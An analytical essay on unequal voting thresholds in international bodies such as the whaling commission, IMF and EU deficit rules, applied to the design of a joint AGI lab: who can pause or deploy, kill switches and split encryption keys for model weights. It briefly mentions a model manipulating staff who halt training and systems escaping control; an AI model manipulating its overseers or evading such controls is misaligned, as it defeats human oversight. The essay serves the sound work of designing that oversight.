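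Komatsu denied buying votes. In a statement published by Scoop (2002), he said that Japan gave India, which opposed whaling, 187 times as much aid as it gave St Vincent and the Grenadines, which supported it. But India had nearly 10,000 times as many people, so St Vincent received roughly 50 times as much per person. The per-person figure doesn't prove much either, since small islands tend to receive more aid per person from every donor.

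A better test is whether a country's aid changes when its votes do. Miller and Dolsak (2007), in *Issue Linkages in International Environmental Policy*, found a significant association between Japanese aid and voting records in the Commission. Dippel objects that they ignored the effect of joining the Commission and looked only at Japanese aid, so they could not tell whether other donors' aid moved the same way. When Dippel reran their analysis to compare each country with itself over time, the result disappeared.

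Dippel combines commission votes from 1991 to 2006 with data on aid to 148 countries from Japan, which supported whaling, and from the United States, Britain and France, which opposed it. He counts a country as pro-whaling in any year when it voted with Japan on more than 75 percent of proposals. He then tests whether aid from Japan and aid from the other three donors moved in opposite directions when a country changed sides or joined the commission. This comparison helps to rule out causes that would affect aid from all four donors alike, such as a recipient becoming richer.

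In years when a country voted with Japan, it received about $11 more per person in Japanese aid and, on average, $8 to $12 less from the three opponents. The increase in Japanese aid came after the country joined Japan's side, and was about $9 per person a year later and $18 from the second year on. That is large compared with Japan's average of $7 across all recipients, but for a country of 80,000 people, roughly the size of Antigua and Barbuda, $18 per person is only about $1.4 million a year.

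The evidence that the other three donors punished countries for their votes is weaker. Their aid to a country had already begun to fall three or four years before the country joined Japan's side, and after allowing for that trend, Dippel cannot distinguish the further drop from it. Countries that were losing Western aid may have been the most willing to work with Japan.

Five Caribbean islands account for most of Dippel's result for Japan, and many other countries joined Japan's side only in the last three years of the data. Japan may also have been building closer relations with these governments more broadly, with whaling votes as one part of that effort. The study is the best available evidence that Japan rewarded votes, but it cannot show that the countries would have voted differently without the money.

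In 2010 the *Sunday Times* secretly filmed officials from six developing countries negotiating a price with reporters who posed as agents of a Swiss billionaire seeking votes against whaling, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Japanese vote buying the buzz of whaling meet* (2010).

Japan's side never came close to the three-quarters majority needed to lift the ban, which raises the question of why Japan would pay for votes. Dippel, who mistakenly gives the required share as two-thirds, suggests that Japan wanted the simple majorities that pass resolutions. A wish to block new restrictions is probably at least as good an explanation. Under the three-quarters rule, one vote against a new sanctuary offsets three votes for it, so a donor needs few allies to block one.

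### Two attempts at a deal

By 2007 members had largely stopped holding contested votes, and they spent the next three years looking for a compromise. In April 2010 the Commission's chairman, Cristián Maquieira of Chile, proposed a ten-year arrangement. The ban would formally remain, but Japan, Norway and Iceland would accept international observers and catch limits below what they were then taking. Japan's limit for Antarctic minke whales would be 400 a year, falling to 200 after five years.

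Members discussed the plan in private in Agadir, Morocco, that June and gave up without a vote. Australia and many Latin American states would not approve any commercial catch, while Japan would not agree to end its Antarctic hunt. Each side could accept the lack of a deal because the ban remained in force and the three whaling states were still catching whales under exceptions to it.

Japan tried again in September 2018, in Florianópolis, Brazil. It proposed catch limits for abundant stocks and a new committee on sustainable whaling. It also wanted governments to amend the convention so that a simple majority could change the Schedule if the relevant committee had already agreed by consensus. Japan presented this as a bargain because the lower threshold would have made both sanctuaries and catch limits easier to adopt. Members rejected the package by 41 votes to 27, with two abstentions,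 so it would have failed even under a simple majority rule.

### Leaving when the ban cannot be lifted

Norway is not bound by the ban because it objected within the time limit. It paused its commercial hunt after the 1987 season, resumed it in 1993 and now sets its own quotas. Japan, Peru and the Soviet Union also objected, but Japan withdrew its objection after the United States threatened to shut Japanese boats out of American fishing grounds. Dippel cites the lawyer David Caron's view that several more states would have opted out without such pressure.

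After giving up its objection, Japan used a different exception. The convention lets a member issue permits to kill whales for scientific research without a vote by the other members. Japan issued such permits every year from 1987 and sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as scientific research. Japan stopped for one season and then began a new programme.

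Iceland had not objected to the ban in 1982, so it was bound by it. It left the Commission in 1992 and later asked to return with a reservation, a statement that it did not accept the ban. Members refused in 2001 and again in May 2002, but that October they readmitted Iceland by 19 votes to 18, with Iceland itself voting. A majority of one was enough to readmit Iceland without binding it to the ban, although lifting the ban for everyone would have taken three-quarters of the votes. Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

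Three months after its defeat in Brazil, Japan announced that it would leave the Commission. Its withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019, and its whalers went out the next day. Japan now hunts commercially in its own waters but no longer in the Antarctic. Its yearly catch fell from more than 600 whales under its last research permits to about 300 in 2020. Japan's departure therefore meant that fewer whales were killed, but the Commission lost what influence it had over Japan's catch.

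### The Commission without Japan

Japan's former allies have continued the campaign. Antigua and Barbuda, which voted for the ban in 1982, proposed pro-whaling resolutions in 2022, 2024 and 2026. Gilkes (2026), in *Whose Whales?*, reports that the country's government acknowledges a long diplomatic relationship with Japan, and that about two-thirds of its citizens oppose commercial whaling.

In 2022, supporters of whaling also blocked a sanctuary in the South Atlantic by staying out of the room, which left too few members for a quorum. In 2024, Antigua and Barbuda withdrew a proposal to overturn the ban (The Tico Times, *Global Whaling Ban Stays in Place After IWC Meeting*, 2024), and members passed an EU resolution supporting the ban.

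The latest meeting, in Hobart, Australia, ended on 2 October 2026 with much the same result. Antigua and Barbuda, Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo had proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that included a path back to commercial hunting. Alberts reports that Grenada withdrew it on the last day. According to the campaign group OceanCare's *IWC70*, Antigua and Barbuda also tried and failed to block the Commission's budget.

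The proposal for a South Atlantic sanctuary fell four votes short in Hobart. Astro Awani's *Cadangan wujudkan santuari paus Atlantik Selatan sekali lagi terhalang* quotes Greenpeace as saying that Finland and Luxembourg, which support the sanctuary, did not attend. Because only votes cast count, a supporter's absence hurts the proposal less than a no vote would, but the proposal has been close enough to passing for absences to matter.

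### Protection or paralysis

Whaling nations killed nearly 70,000 whales a year in the 1960s, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Asharq Al-Awsat's *South Atlantic Whale Sanctuary Plan Blocked at Int’l Meeting* reports that Norway, Japan and Iceland killed 825 in 2023. Jennifer D. (2026), in *IWC70 Hobart 2026*, puts the total since 1986 at more than 45,000, fewer than whalers used to kill in a single year.

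Most of that decline came before the ban. By the early 1980s the yearly catch had already fallen to roughly 14,000, because whalers had run out of the larger species and the Commission had cut its limits. The Queenslander's *'Not all good news' amid whale conservation anniversary* (2026) reports that some 50,000 humpbacks, the usual example of recovery, were making their annual journey to Antarctic waters, but the Commission had protected the species since the 1960s. The ban did more for minke whales, which whalers were still taking by the thousand. Weak demand for the meat has also helped, as Norway's whalers catch far fewer whales than their government allows.

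Supporters of the ban argue that the high threshold kept a temporary majority, perhaps one obtained by buying votes, from undoing decades of protection. Their best example is the 2006 declaration. Critics reply that members adopted the ban because they were unsure how many whales there were, promised to reconsider it, and then kept it after their own scientists had found a cautious way to set catch limits. The critics are right about the promise, but the science is less one-sided, since the Commission's estimate of Antarctic minke whales fell from about 720,000 to 515,000 between two sets of surveys. Many governments had also come to oppose whaling on principle, regardless of population estimates.

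Both arguments give the threshold more credit, or blame, than the votes support:

| Year and proposal | For / against | Share in favour | Share needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973, moratorium | 8 / 5 | 62 percent | 75 percent | Failed |
| 1982, zero catch limits | 25 / 7 | 78 percent | 75 percent | Passed |
| 2006, St Kitts declaration | 33 / 32 | 51 percent | Over 50 percent | Passed |
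| 2018, Japan's package | 27 / 41 | 40 percent | 75 percent | Failed |
| 2018, South Atlantic sanctuary | 39 / 25 | 61 percent | 75 percent | Failed |
| 2024, resolution supporting the ban | 37 / 12 | 76 percent | Over 50 percent | Passed |
| 2024, South Atlantic sanctuary | 40 / 14 | 74 percent | 75 percent | Failed |

The 2018 sanctuary figures come from Earth Negotiations Bulletin, and those for 2024 from EIA's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling* and Asharq Al-Awsat. Three of these proposals would have protected whales and had majority support, but failed only because they needed three-quarters. Japan's package would have failed under either threshold. The high threshold may have discouraged supporters of whaling from forcing a vote on the ban in 2006, when they were strongest. A simple-majority rule would also have given both sides more reason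 to recruit supporters, so the actual votes are an uncertain guide to who would have won under it.

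## What the cases share and which states gained

The whaling commission requires three-quarters of the votes to set or change a catch limit. The other bodies have all had at least one rule with unequal thresholds, often alongside rules with the same threshold in both directions.

| Step | Votes to take it | Votes to stop or undo it | Default | Who can block | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF: allocate SDRs | 85 percent of voting power | Majority of votes cast, for later instalments | No allocation; approved instalments continue | Allocation: the United States alone. Cut: half the votes | Four rounds of allocations; apparently no cut |
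| IMF: suspend operating rules in an emergency | 85 percent of voting power | Majority of voting power | Rules apply; a suspension expires within a year unless extended | Suspension: the United States alone. Early end: half the votes | Apparently never |
| Security Council: sanctions with no end date | Nine of 15, no veto | The same | No sanctions; existing ones continue | Either way: any permanent member, or any seven members | Often |
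| Security Council: return of Iran sanctions | None; one participant's notice | Nine of 15, no veto | Sanctions return after 30 days | Continued relief: any permanent member, or any seven members | Once, in 2025 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987: halve CFC use | None; the treaty set the cut | Two-thirds of parties voting, with two-thirds of consumption | The cut goes ahead | Cancellation: the United States or the EEC with one large partner, or over a third of parties voting | Never; replaced in 1990 |
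| Montreal Protocol, since 1990: adjust a control | Two-thirds of parties voting, with a majority in both groups | The same | Existing limits stay | Either way: half of either group, or over a third of parties voting | Often, but apparently always by consensus |
| WTO: adopt a dispute ruling | None | Every member present | Adoption, unless a party appeals | Rejection: the winner alone | Over 200 disputes; no rejection |
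| WTO: appoint appeal judges | Consensus | None; terms expire | Posts stay empty | Appointment: any member present | Blocked since 2017 |
| Chemical weapons: challenge inspection | None; one member's request | 31 of 41 | Inspection | Stopping: 11 members | Never |
| Test-ban treaty: inspection | 30 of 51 | 26 of 51, after the progress report | No inspection; one under way continues | Starting: 22 members. Stopping: 26 | Treaty not in force |
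| Seabed Authority: approve a recommended plan | None | Two-thirds of those voting, with a majority in every chamber | Approval | Rejection: two members of a chamber of four | About 30 exploration contracts; no mining by the end of 2025 |
| Whaling commission: change catch limits | Three-quarters of votes cast | The same | Existing limits stay | Either way: over a quarter of votes cast | Ban adopted in 1982, never lifted |

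Only three of these rules, the two IMF clauses and the test-ban inspection rule, let members stop something already under way with fewer votes than it took to start. No organization seems ever to have used any of them. The unequal rules with a substantial record of use, on trade rulings, Iran and seabed exploration, all made it easier to take a step than to stop it.

High thresholds that apply in both directions have mostly served states with a large block of votes or a veto granted to them by name, above all the United States at the IMF and the five permanent members of the Security Council. Rules that let a step go ahead on one party's initiative have sometimes helped much smaller states. Ecuador and its fellow complainants won a trade ruling that the European Community could not block, and Nauru triggered a legal deadline for the whole Seabed Authority. But Ecuador had the support of the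 United States, and Nauru's deadline passed without any mining.

### The default matters once somebody acts

The effect of a voting threshold depends mostly on the default, which is what happens if no decision passes. The UN sanctions on Iran are the clearest example. Russia and China opposed both the sanctions and the panel that was to monitor them, but they could stop only the panel, because the sanctions returned by default and the panel needed new approval.

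Chemical weapons inspections fit this claim least well, because a default has no effect until someone starts the procedure, and no state has ever requested an inspection.

The European Union's rule on fining governments for excessive deficits is a harder test, because it gave an official body a legal duty to start the process.

### The fines that Spain and Portugal did not pay

EU governments are supposed to keep their budget deficits within 3 percent of GDP. In November 2003 France and Germany were both over the limit, and the finance ministers in the Council declined to approve the next steps that the European Commission had recommended against them. In 2011, during the euro debt crisis, the EU reversed the default for fines on states that use the euro. According to the European Parliament, the purpose was to trigger sanctions more automatically. The change was also meant to limit the Council's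 role in sanctions, according to the preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union (2011).

The chapter of the regulation headed *Sanctions in the Corrective Part of the Stability and Growth Pact* sets out the procedure:

1. The Council decides, under its ordinary voting rule, that a state has not taken effective action to correct its deficit.
2. Within 20 days, the Commission must recommend a fine of 0.2 percent of that state's GDP in the previous year.
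3. The fine stands unless the Council rejects it by a qualified majority within 10 days.

Only euro-area governments vote on a fine, and the accused state does not. A qualified majority to reject a fine has to represent 65 percent of the population of the states voting, so Germany, France and any third state could together keep a fine on Spain or Portugal in place. The Commission can recommend a smaller fine or none because of exceptional economic circumstances or after a reasoned request from the accused state.

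On 12 July 2016 the Council decided that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action. The standard fine would have been about €2 billion for Spain and more than €350 million for Portugal. Both countries asked the Commission not to fine them, and on 27 July it recommended cancelling the fines. The Council agreed in August.

Fines were unattractive because both countries had been through years of austerity and Britain had voted to leave the EU only a month earlier. Even Germany's finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, who usually favoured strict enforcement, reportedly lobbied commissioners against fines.

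The reversed majority was never used, because there was no fine for the Council to reject. It was meant to stop ministers from protecting one another, but it left the main decision to the Commission, which had its own political concerns. After the Commission recommended cancellation, any minister who still wanted a fine would have needed a qualified majority to amend the recommendation.

The threat may have had some effect, since Portugal brought its deficit below 3 percent that year, although economic recovery helped too. But no government had paid a fine over its deficit by the end of 2025.

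Under the same regulation, the Council can also fine a state for misreporting its statistics, but only if it votes in favour. The Commission opened an investigation into Spain in July 2014, according to Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation. A year later the Council fined Spain €18.9 million because the region of Valencia had misreported its spending. Spain had to pay this fine even though it needed the Council's approval, but escaped another that would have taken effect unless ministers rejected it. The voting rule probably mattered less than the clear misconduct in Valencia and the small size of the fine.

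### Who makes the proposal and who classifies it

The Commission's role supports the claim that power goes to whoever makes the proposal. The experts who recommend seabed mining plans have similar power, as does the IMF's Managing Director over cuts in allocations.

However, a proposer may not be independent. Malis, Rosendorff and Smith (2026), in *Limits of Expertise*, model an organization whose staff bias their recommendations towards what powerful states want. In the model, the more expert the staff are, the less they do this, and the less a large share of the votes is worth. A powerful state therefore has reason to take part only if the staff's expertise is limited.

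The power to classify a decision can also determine the outcome. *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* (Payton 2010) describes how delegates at the UN conference that negotiated the law of the sea could not vote on a text until two-thirds of them had agreed that all efforts at consensus had failed. A little over a third could therefore postpone every vote. According to Forethought, the chairman of the board of Intelsat, an international satellite organization, ruled on whether a question was procedural, and overruling the chairman took a two-thirds majority. Rulings by presidents of the Security Council have similarly stood unless overruled.

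The vacancies for WTO appeal judges fit this claim least well, since Colombia's repeated proposals to fill them have all failed. Making a proposal gives a state power mainly when other states need votes to reject it. When a single objection can block the proposal, the state that objects has the power.

Classification also has limits. In 2020, the United States claimed that it was still a participant in the Iran nuclear deal, but other governments did not accept this.

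### How rules work when nobody votes

Most of these bodies rarely hold a contested vote. Payton argues that states instead bargain "in the shadow of the vote", settling for roughly what they would expect to get from a vote. States that expect to lose a vote have the most reason to want consensus. Rich countries therefore pressed for it at the law of the sea conference, where developing countries could outvote them. At the IMF, where votes are weighted, consensus was a concession to poorer members.

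Payton looked for evidence in the founding charters of 102 organizations that allow decisions without unanimity. Eighteen of the charters include both voting rules and an instruction to seek consensus. A major power helped found 78 percent of these organizations, compared with 59 percent of the rest. This is the pattern Payton expected, but with so few organizations the difference could be due to chance.

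The whaling commission is a partial exception, because its members voted often for decades. The WTO fits the claim less well. Its treaty allows most decisions to pass by majority, so a state that objects alone should expect to lose a vote and accept whatever compromise it can get. But members let the moratorium on digital duties lapse rather than vote on extending it.

Zamora (1980), in *Voting in International Economic Organizations*, argued that consensus does not obstruct such bodies, partly because a lone dissenter can only force a vote. That holds only if members are willing to vote. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) recommended reviving the vote as a last resort, partly so that members would block decisions only to defend important interests. Members have not revived it, which suggests that bargaining depends on the rule governments expect one another to use,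 whatever the treaty allows.

### When the losers can walk away

States that lose under a voting rule often avoid or delay the result. Japan left the whaling commission, Norway objected to its ban in time to be exempt from it, and the US Congress delayed an IMF reform for five years.

Rich countries can also withhold money. In 1966 developing countries used their majority in the UN General Assembly to create a lending fund that they would control. Zamora notes that the fund failed, partly because rich countries disliked its voting structure and would not pay into it.

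The African Development Bank had the opposite problem. It excluded countries from outside Africa to escape their political influence, and then struggled to raise private capital without them. In 1973 it helped set up a separate fund in which rich countries received half of the votes.

States seem to expect such trouble when they write the rules. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied organizations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that clauses allowing members to leave were more common where members could be outvoted than where decisions had to be unanimous. They suggest that weaker states want the right to leave as insurance against later changes in policy.

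Some states have the right to leave but cannot risk using it. The claim that losers leave fits the poorer members of the IMF worst. Developing countries have demanded more votes there since at least the 1970s, but few have withdrawn, because they may need to borrow. Leaving or refusing to pay is a much stronger threat from a state whose money or cooperation the others need. A table of votes and vetoes therefore understates the power of the strongest states, even in bodies where every state has one vote.

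### What studies of many organizations find

Case studies can mislead if the cases are unusual, so research on larger numbers of organizations is a useful check. In Randolph's 1971 study of 80 governmental bodies, cited by Zamora, those that decided matters vital to their members were the most likely to have strict voting requirements, weighted votes and many special majorities.

In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes (2014) survey the main systems and find all of them unsatisfactory. In their view, the underlying difficulty is designing a system that allows efficient decisions while protecting members' legitimate interests. A higher threshold makes it harder to reach decisions, but also harder for a majority to exploit a minority. They expect members with similar interests to accept lower thresholds, because such members have less to fear from one another.

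Posner and Sykes suggest that "quadratic voting" could in theory resolve the problem. Voters buy votes at a cost that rises with the square of the number they buy, so ten votes cost 100 times as much as one. Voters can show how strongly they feel, but it is expensive for them to dominate. Posner and Sykes concede that governments are unlikely to adopt the system soon.

*Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) has the broadest data, sorting the founding rules of 266 organizations created between 1944 and 2005 into three types. About 45 percent of the organizations were majoritarian, meaning that members had equal votes and none could block a decision alone, whether the threshold was a simple or a special majority. About 35 percent required unanimity, so members had equal votes and any one of them could block a decision. About 20 percent had weighted votes, which gave some members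 more voting power than others.

Blake and Payton then estimated how an organization's purpose and founders affected the probability that it would have each type of rule:

| Feature of the organization | Rule it makes more likely | Increase in probability |
|---|---|---|
| It is a bank or fund | Weighted | 76 percentage points |
| It regulates a commodity, such as oil | Weighted | 30 points |
| A major power is among the founders | Weighted | 8 points |
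| It deals with international security | Unanimity | 48 points |
| It deals with other economic matters | Unanimity | 36 points |

Organizations with more founders are also less likely to require unanimity. For an organization with none of these features, the estimated probability is about 50 percent with five founders, about 25 percent with 15 and close to zero with more than 40. Large groups seem to avoid unanimity because one member would nearly always object.

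These results do not cover thresholds that depend on the direction of a decision. Blake and Payton recorded one rule for each organization, the one its highest body used for ordinary policy decisions when the organization was founded. They left out later changes and exceptional decisions, such as admitting members. Their data would not include a clause that makes it easier to cut an IMF allocation than to approve one.

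*Measuring International Authority* (Hooghe and Marks 2016) scores each organization in a given year on 34 items. It covers the admission and suspension of members separately, which could allow at least one comparison between a decision and its near reversal.

### Why outcomes cannot simply be credited to the rule

The effects of voting rules are hard to measure because states choose rules that suit them. If development banks with weighted votes lent more than banks with equal votes, the difference could come from the voting rule or from the wealth of the banks' contributors. Weighted voting attracts rich contributors, and a bank with rich contributors would probably lend more under any rule.

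Zamora found that the most efficient agencies tended to have weighted votes and also reached the most consensus, according to Forethought. But these agencies had narrow tasks, objective criteria for decisions and capable staff, all of which could explain their efficiency.

Comparing organizations that are alike except in their voting rules requires knowing what else influenced the choice of rule, which is only partly understood. Tallberg and Vikberg (2024), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, point out that scholars have long expected democracies and autocracies to design organizations differently but have found little support for this. Blake and Payton also found that the founders' average level of democracy had no significant effect on the voting rule.

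Selection also affects what can be inferred from the unused rules. Governments may have accepted a low threshold for cutting IMF allocations because they thought it would seldom matter. If so, their agreement is weak evidence that they would accept a similar rule if they expected to lose from it.

Some conclusions hold despite this problem. The text and the distribution of votes determine who can block a decision, whatever the reasons for choosing them.

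Comparisons within a single dispute are also more reliable than comparisons between organizations. In the Iran and North Korea cases, the sanctions and the panel of experts had the same subject and the same main opponents but different defaults. The banana trade disputes are a weaker example because more than the default changed.

If states adopt a rule in cases where they expect it to work, those cases should make the rule look better than it is. The EU's failure to fine Spain and Portugal is therefore more informative, because governments had chosen the rule to make fines more automatic.

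## What the record offers the designers of a joint AI lab

Researchers have proposed several AI projects that governments would run together, but few of the proposals include voting rules. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes them in its proposal for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

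Forethought presents the proposal as unfinished and expects many of its details to be wrong. In a footnote to the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, the author says they have become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable at all. The details are still useful because they let readers work out who could stop the project.

### Who could pause and who could deploy

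The project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries that agree not to train the most advanced models themselves. The project would sell the remaining 23 percent in stages to other countries and to companies. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, and companies would have no vote.

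Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions, including deployment, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine). A pause is not listed as a major decision, so it would presumably need only a simple majority.

Stopping therefore has a lower threshold than starting, but the other members still could not halt anything without the United States, because together they hold at most 48 percent. The United States could pass a pause alone with its 52 percent. It could also end the pause alone, unless resuming counted as a deployment.

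The eight allies have more influence over deployment. The United States would need five other founders to agree before deploying a system, so any four founders could keep it switched off. But the draft treaty in the proposal's appendix omits this requirement and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under that version, the allies, with 15 percent of the votes, could not block a deployment if the United States found enough support elsewhere.

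The United States might not even need that support. Equity that companies hold carries no votes, and neither, presumably, does equity that the project has not yet sold. Both raise the American share of the votes:

| Equity that carries votes | US share of the votes | Further equity needed for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52.0 percent | 14.7 points |
| 90 percent (companies hold 10) | 57.8 percent | 8.0 points |
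| 77 percent (companies hold 23, or nobody has bought it) | 67.5 percent | None |
| 67 percent (only founders vote) | 77.6 percent | None |

If all the equity carries votes, the nine founders together have 67 percent, just over two-thirds. If companies hold 22 points or more, the United States has two-thirds by itself and, under the draft treaty, could deploy a system without any partner's support. The count of founding members is therefore the more important safeguard, and a treaty based on this proposal should keep it.

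The same count could let the allies halt the project. If deployment needs six of the nine founders, a halt could need four. The two thresholds are compatible because six votes to deploy and four to halt would require ten founders. The United States would have to accept that four allies could halt a project in which it held most of the equity.

The draft treaty also requires the project to follow a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules that makes further development depend on safety measures. Such a policy could automatically trigger a pause, without a vote, when a model failed a test. But members would have to adopt the policy by two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block it, and the draft does not specify what happens until a policy is adopted. The Seabed Authority's members face a similar problem because they have never agreed on mining regulations.

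### Kill switches and split keys

Forethought would add two physical controls that do not depend on equity. The first is a set of kill switches in the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to the switches in case the United States tried to take over the data centres after the project built AGI.

The proposal leaves unclear whether one leader could use a switch alone. If so, any one of the nine founders could halt the system, giving each a veto over keeping it running. If all nine had to agree, the United States could block a halt, and the switches would be useless against the danger they are meant to prevent.

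Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept shared switches. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the project's chips and could destroy only its own if it thought others were breaking the agreement. American chips would keep running if another founder did this. Destroying chips is also expensive and slow to reverse, so it would work better as a threat than as a way to pause for a safety check.

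The second control applies to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. The project would encrypt the weights, if this proved technically feasible, and distribute the parts among the founders so that decrypting them took two-thirds of the founding members. Shamir's Secret Sharing, a method the proposal mentions, could do this with the encryption key. For a threshold of six, the designers would hide the key k in a random polynomial of degree five,

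f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵,

and give each founder the value of f at a different nonzero point. Six values are enough to reconstruct the polynomial and read off k. With the arithmetic done in a finite field, five values reveal nothing about the key.

Requiring six founders to combine their parts of the key would enforce the threshold for starting a model, even against a member that ignored the vote. It would not stop a model already running, because whoever ran it would have a decrypted copy. To make that possible, the hardware would have to erase the copy at intervals and require six founders to approve again. Permission to run would then expire like a measure with a sunset clause, and any four founders could halt the model by withholding their parts of the key at the next renewal. The proposal includes no such arrangement, and it would work only if nobody could make a second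 decrypted copy.

### What Intelsat does and does not show

Much of the proposal's structure comes from Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and European states set it up in 1964 under interim agreements. Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the network, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.5 percent, however many states joined.

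Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 percent between them, so at least one European state had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent if members had not agreed within 60 days. The United States could then proceed with just Canada, Japan and Australia, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it by themselves.

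The 60-day clause depended on time and favoured going ahead. If a joint AI lab applied it to deployment, a two-month disagreement could end with the system in use. Forethought's proposal does not include the clause, and the lab's designers would be wise to leave it out.

Intelsat is evidence that allies will join a project one country dominates. It launched its first satellite in 1965 and had global coverage by 1969. It provides less evidence about how its voting thresholds would have worked in a serious dispute, because members made most decisions unanimously.

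The allies also obtained a promise to renegotiate. Permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40 percent. The United States had accepted losing influence later in return for control over early choices, such as the type of satellite. Forethought's draft treaty includes a similar promise, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. This would be a worse deal for the allies than the one in 1964, because a lab might make its most dangerous deployments before the new terms applied.

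### How other proposals would stop a project

In an early proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) made stopping the default. They described an international facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The facility would first try to make models at the existing level of capability provably safe. If it could not, it would stop building and wait for new evidence. They cited the Montreal Protocol as a precedent for collective restraint, but they did not propose voting thresholds or specify who would decide whether a model had been proven safe.

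Later proposals name the people who could order a stop. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, gives a much fuller procedure, though for a project run by the US government alone:

1. Any member of the technical staff who suspects an extreme and imminent risk can halt a training run. A designated colleague carries out the instruction, and stays away from the model so that it cannot manipulate them.
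2. The person who ordered the halt must justify it, for example in a report to the project's compliance and risk teams within an hour.
3. If the threat is credible, it goes within several more hours to a board of technical experts and a senior official.
4. The board decides whether to resume training or extend the pause. Resuming takes a supermajority, after the technical team has presented evidence that it is safe.

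The president could also order a halt. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each new stage, such as starting a training run, using the model inside the project or giving it access to more systems.

This clearly makes stopping easier than starting, but it leaves a gap. Longer pauses need approval from more senior people, while resuming needs a supermajority. If a five-member board needs four votes to resume and splits three to two in favour, it has too few votes to resume and no majority to extend the pause. The requirement to prove safety first suggests that training should stay paused, but a treaty would need to say so explicitly.

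*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries other than the United States and China pool their computing power and researchers to catch up with the leaders. It calls for rapid decisions and warns against long searches for consensus, but it does not propose a threshold for deployment or a rule for halting. No member would dominate such a project as the United States would dominate Forethought's, so it would be easier to arrange equal votes and a rule letting a minority of members halt work, though a group trying to catch up would also lose more from each pause.

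*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to stop dangerous development rather than a joint lab. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, which is fewer than were used to train some models that already existed in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so either country could block a run.

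A technical body could order a pause if a permitted run showed worrying results. But the United States and China, the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, could each veto that body's decisions. This veto makes a run hard to start, but read literally, it also lets either country cancel a pause alone. The drafters could fix this by exempting pause orders from the veto for a set period.

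*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) gives explicit thresholds for an AI agent that is already in use or ready for it. People affected by the agent contribute a special currency for or against letting it run. The support on each side is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions, so many small contributions count for more than one large contribution of the same total. For example, if five supporters contribute 4 each, the support in favor is (5 × 2)² = 100. If one opponent contributes 36, the support against is 36, and net support is 64.

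The agent may start if net support reaches one threshold and may continue if net support stays above a second, which can be lower than the first but not higher. With thresholds of 70 and 50, for example, net support of 64 would be too little to start the agent but enough to keep it running. The test-ban treaty has a similar gap. The permission also expires at the end of each period, so supporters must renew their support. The model requires a separate safety certificate regardless of support, and its scope excludes catastrophic or irreversible harm. It could therefore help a lab decide whether to keep an ordinary product running, but not whether to release a system that might escape control.

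| Project or agreement | To start or deploy | To halt | To resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project modelled on Intelsat | Two-thirds of votes, plus six of nine founders in one version | Majority of votes; perhaps a kill switch | Majority of votes, unless it counts as deployment |
| MAGIC | Proof of safety | No proof of safety | New evidence |
| Centralized US project | Supermajority of the board | One staff member or the president | Supermajority of the board |
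| US–China agreement | Both countries' inspectors, for mid-sized runs | Technical body, subject to either country's veto | Technical body, subject to either country's veto |
| Thresholds for deployed agents | Higher level of net support | Net support below a lower level | Higher level of net support |

### Settling in advance who classifies a decision

At the Security Council, the double veto made the choice of voting rule as important as the vote itself. Forethought's draft treaty could create the same problem. Under the draft, "when to deploy a model" is a major decision, but it is unclear whether withdrawing a model is one too. Enforcing the project's agreements is also a major decision, so a member could argue that a pause to enforce the safety policy needs a two-thirds vote. If members settled such questions by an ordinary vote, the United States would decide which threshold applied.

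This lesson transfers well, because the problem comes from a treaty's wording, not its subject. AI makes the problem somewhat harder, because a lab may use a model internally long before the public can, and may then update it every few weeks. A treaty would have to define which of these steps count as deployment. The checkpoints that Hastings-Woodhouse lists are a good start, because they include internal use and each expansion of a model's access.

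Someone must still decide the doubtful cases. Forethought's draft provides for an expert committee to determine, if necessary, when the project has reached AGI, and members could let it decide these cases too. The experts would then have considerable power, as the Seabed Authority's Commission does. A simpler rule would treat any disputed motion to stop something as a halt, subject to the lower threshold, and let members argue about its classification afterwards.

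### Deciding whether a halt expires

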